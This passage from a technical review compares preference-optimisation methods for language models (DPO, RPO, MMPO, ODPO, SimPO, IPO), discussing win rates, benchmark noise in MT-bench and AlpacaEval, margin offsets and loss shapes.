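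The rows with a learnt reward model are closer to training on human feedback. Offline DPO, trained directly on the preferences that the reward model learnt from, did better by 13 points at 8B and 30 points at 70B.

Online training is more exposed to a reward model's errors because it searches for high-scoring responses, including ones unlike those in the preference data. Offline DPO trains on fixed responses, so it cannot do this. The learnt-reward results may overstate performance, because the team picked checkpoints by the true judge's scores on validation prompts. A developer who saw only the learnt reward model's scores, which kept rising, could easily keep a worse checkpoint.

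The study doesn't include offline RPO with a learnt reward model. This experiment would show how much an imperfect reward model harms a graded loss when the policy can't exploit the reward model's errors by generating new responses. The errors would still distort the targets, but only for responses already in the dataset.

Repeated offline rounds are a compromise between offline and online training. They are more efficient than online training because the model can generate all of a round's responses in parallel. The team tried them with ordinary DPO on the 8B model, and the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 68.6% after one round to 81.2% after two and 84.5% after three. Each round used new prompts as well as new responses, so sampling new responses isn't the only cause of the gain. But the gain of about 16 points came without any graded signal, and it is far larger than any difference between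 offline DPO and the KL form of RPO.

This result also suggests that more rounds of DPO would have produced some of the improvement that Nemotron-4 340B got from its three rounds of RPO. However, Nemotron's rounds reused one preference dataset instead of sampling new responses each time.

### Noise in MT-bench

Much of the evidence for MMPO and SteerLM comes from MT-bench. Sun and colleagues checked how well this benchmark detects differences in training. They trained the 8B model three times on each of two preference datasets, one from LMSYS prompts and the other from synthetic prompts, and measured its progress with the judge and MT-bench.

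The judge's scores rose steadily and differed between the two datasets. On LMSYS test prompts, the model trained on LMSYS prompts won 70.5% of the time, and the model trained on synthetic prompts won 67.3%. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on synthetic prompts did better, winning 73.3% of the time compared with 71.6%. MT-bench scores fluctuated too much during training to show a difference between the datasets.

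This comparison is somewhat unfair to MT-bench. Training optimised the judge's scores directly, so they should rise more smoothly than the MT-bench marks, which the team got from Mistral Large 2. A model's scores from the judge can also improve without its marks from Mistral improving. Still, MT-bench is a small test, with 80 questions of two turns each, or 160 marks per model. If the marks have a standard deviation of 2 points, their average has a standard error of about 0.16.

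Kim and colleagues' filtering tests suggest even more noise between training runs. When they removed tied UltraFeedback pairs, the score dropped by an unexplained 0.47 points, more than three times MMPO's lead over DPO on the same data.

If a difference must be at least half a point to count on its own, none of MMPO's gains on UltraFeedback is large enough, as they were at most 0.17. By the same standard, conservative DPO's score of 0.28 below plain DPO is too small a gap to show that giving every pair the same soft target is harmful. SteerLM 2.0's lead of 0.24 over DPO on Llama 3 70B is also too small, but IPO's deficit of 0.90 is large enough.

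MMPO's leads on SHP were larger, at 0.44 for the 2B model and 0.74 for the 7B model. DPO's score on SHP also rose with each stricter filtering threshold, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But MMPO's lead over the best filtered DPO model is only 0.15, so the results don't show that soft targets are better than deleting the pairs with narrow margins.

MMPO was also ahead in all five comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, this would happen about 3% of the time. The comparisons are not independent, because they share authors, tuning procedures and in some cases base models, but MMPO may still have a small real benefit on UltraFeedback.

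A test with deliberately flipped labels gives some further support for soft targets on noisy data. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* reports results for SimPO and a smoothed version that gives some weight to the reverse preference. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral 7B.

| Labels flipped | SimPO | Smoothed SimPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
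| None | 29.3% | 28.9% | −0.4 |
| 10% | 26.2% | 27.1% | +0.9 |
| 20% | 24.5% | 25.8% | +1.3 |

Smoothing helped more as the labels became noisier, as one would expect if it mainly limits the damage from wrong labels. However, the differences are about the size of the standard error. This kind of smoothing also treats every pair alike. MMPO should do better when errors are concentrated among pairs with narrow margins, as they probably are in Reddit votes, but randomly flipping labels can't test this.

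### ODPO and MMPO on HelpSteer3

Khorasani and colleagues (2026) retrained several earlier methods as baselines for their own. They used HelpSteer3's human strength labels, numbered 1 to 3, and compared each method with DPO on two separate sets of prompts, using a Skywork reward model to judge the answers. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO.

| Method | 1B, 400 prompts | 1B, 800 prompts | 8B, 400 prompts | 8B, 800 prompts |
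|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of 0.75 × strength (ODPO) | 53.9% | 51.4% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Offset of 1 × strength | 50.5% | 50.6% | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| MMPO | 44.5% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| γ-PO | 47.3% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 49.8% |

γ-PO's loss in this experiment was almost identical to DPO's, so the γ-PO row is a useful measure of noise. Its win rate still ranged from 47.3% to 54.6%, and both figures come from the same trained policy on different prompts.

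The two offset methods use the same loss with different values of $\alpha$. Both were above 50% in every test, but only the larger offset at 8B exceeded γ-PO's range on both sets of prompts. The smaller offset did better at 1B and the larger one at 8B, so neither value was consistently better. On the 800 prompts at 8B, the larger offset raised the average reward by only 0.32, and the interval includes zero.

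MMPO lost to DPO in all four tests. This may be partly because training was short. Each policy trained for 150 updates on batches of 128 pairs, or 19,200 pairs, about half of the 36,299 in the dataset. DPO had little chance to overfit in half a pass, and protection against overfitting is one of MMPO's main advantages. The dataset also contains no ties, and several people had judged most of the pairs, so it was less noisy than SHP.

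The tuning results also suggest this. Khorasani and colleagues tried four values of MMPO's $\gamma$ on the 1B model, and the best was 2.2, the largest and therefore the closest to DPO. They did not repeat this search at 8B, where a different value might have worked better.

Differences in learning speed might also have influenced the ranking. At Δ = 0, the push on a "slightly better" pair is 0.73 with the larger offset, 0.68 with the smaller one, 0.5 under DPO and 0.40 under MMPO. The 8B win rates on both sets of prompts follow the same order. In a short run, a loss with a stronger push could make more progress. But AdamW removes some of this advantage by rescaling updates according to the recent size of the gradients, so a longer run would be needed to show whether learning speed affected the ranking.

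Most of these results come from one training run per method. The team repeated training with a second random seed for three 1B variants of its own method, which combine strength margins with a learned scale for each prompt. It compared each variant with a DPO model trained with the same seed. All six win rates on the 800 prompts were between 53% and 56%, and no variant's win rate changed by more than 0.7 points between seeds. This suggests a small but repeatable gain over DPO. However, the variants' answers were 6% to 10% longer than DPO's, and the win rates don't control for length.

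The choice of measure can change which method wins. With 8B models, SimPO beat DPO in 58.9% of comparisons on the 800 prompts. The same SimPO policy scored 15.3% on AlpacaEval, against 16.4% for DPO, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and a correction for length. SimPO's answers on the HelpSteer3 prompts were slightly shorter than DPO's, so length alone can't explain the reversal. The two tests also use different prompts and judges.

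### Margins and the shape of the loss

Margin methods usually change several things about DPO at once. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) separated the changes in more than ten DPO variants into seven components: length normalisation, the shape of the loss, the margin, the reference policy, a prompt-dependent scale, the sampling of training pairs, and an added SFT loss. They tested these components on Llama 3 8B Instruct with AlpacaEval 2.

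Their margin test added a constant offset to DPO, using the best value of $\beta$ they had found. Performance fell steadily as the offset grew. Adding length normalisation didn't change this conclusion. An offset had seemed to help in experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, where DPO with a constant offset of 1 won 54.9% of comparisons with plain DPO. The tuning of $\beta$ may explain the disagreement. An offset keeps the gradient large for longer, so the policy moves further from the reference policy, and lowering $\beta$ has a similar effect. An offset can therefore partly correct for a $\beta$ that is too high, but it may not help once $\beta$ is well tuned.

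Zhao and colleagues class both ODPO's offset and SimPO's as margins, but their test used the same margin for every pair. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from varying the offset with the scores. It does mean that graded methods need to be compared with DPO at a well-tuned $\beta$, since some of their apparent gain over a poorly tuned baseline may be achievable without any scores.

They also explain why a constant margin can help SimPO but not DPO. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the policy's average log-probabilities per token for the two responses, and let $b_w$ and $b_l$ be the reference policy's. The quantities inside the sigmoid are

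$$\text{length-normalised DPO: } \beta\big[(a_w-a_l)-(b_w-b_l)\big], \qquad \text{SimPO: } \beta\big[(a_w-a_l)-\gamma/\beta\big]$$

In SimPO, $\gamma/\beta$ replaces the reference policy's gap, so the margin acts like an imaginary reference policy that favours every preferred response by the same amount. DPO already has a reference policy, so it needs a margin less. Zhao and colleagues' final method mixes the two kinds of reference and adds length normalisation and a prompt-dependent scale. It raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 51.7% without using the size of any score difference.

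Their test of the loss shape helps explain why some methods with finite targets do badly. They tuned DPO and IPO separately, and DPO still did better. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, IPO's length-controlled win rate was also below DPO's on three of four models, by 6.5 to 8.5 points. IPO combines a finite target with a squared error. So does the squared-error form of RPO, which uses graded targets and did badly in NVIDIA's study. The KL form of RPO kept the finite graded targets and matched DPO, so the squared error is a more likely cause of the poor results than the finite target.

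In the same paper, γ-DPO, the DPO version of γ-PO, improves on plain DPO without using any outside scores. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Base model | DPO | γ-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.8% | 47.8% | +1.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.5% | 23.8% | +1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 67.8% | 70.6% | +2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 32.3% | 34.4% | +2.1 |

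A lead of one to three points over DPO on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method benefits from graded scores. QRPO's leads of 2.9 and 2.3 points on Magpie-Air are within that range, while its lead of 10.4 points with Llama on UltraFeedback is well above it. But SimPO, which uses only rankings, led DPO by 7.6 points in the same experiment.
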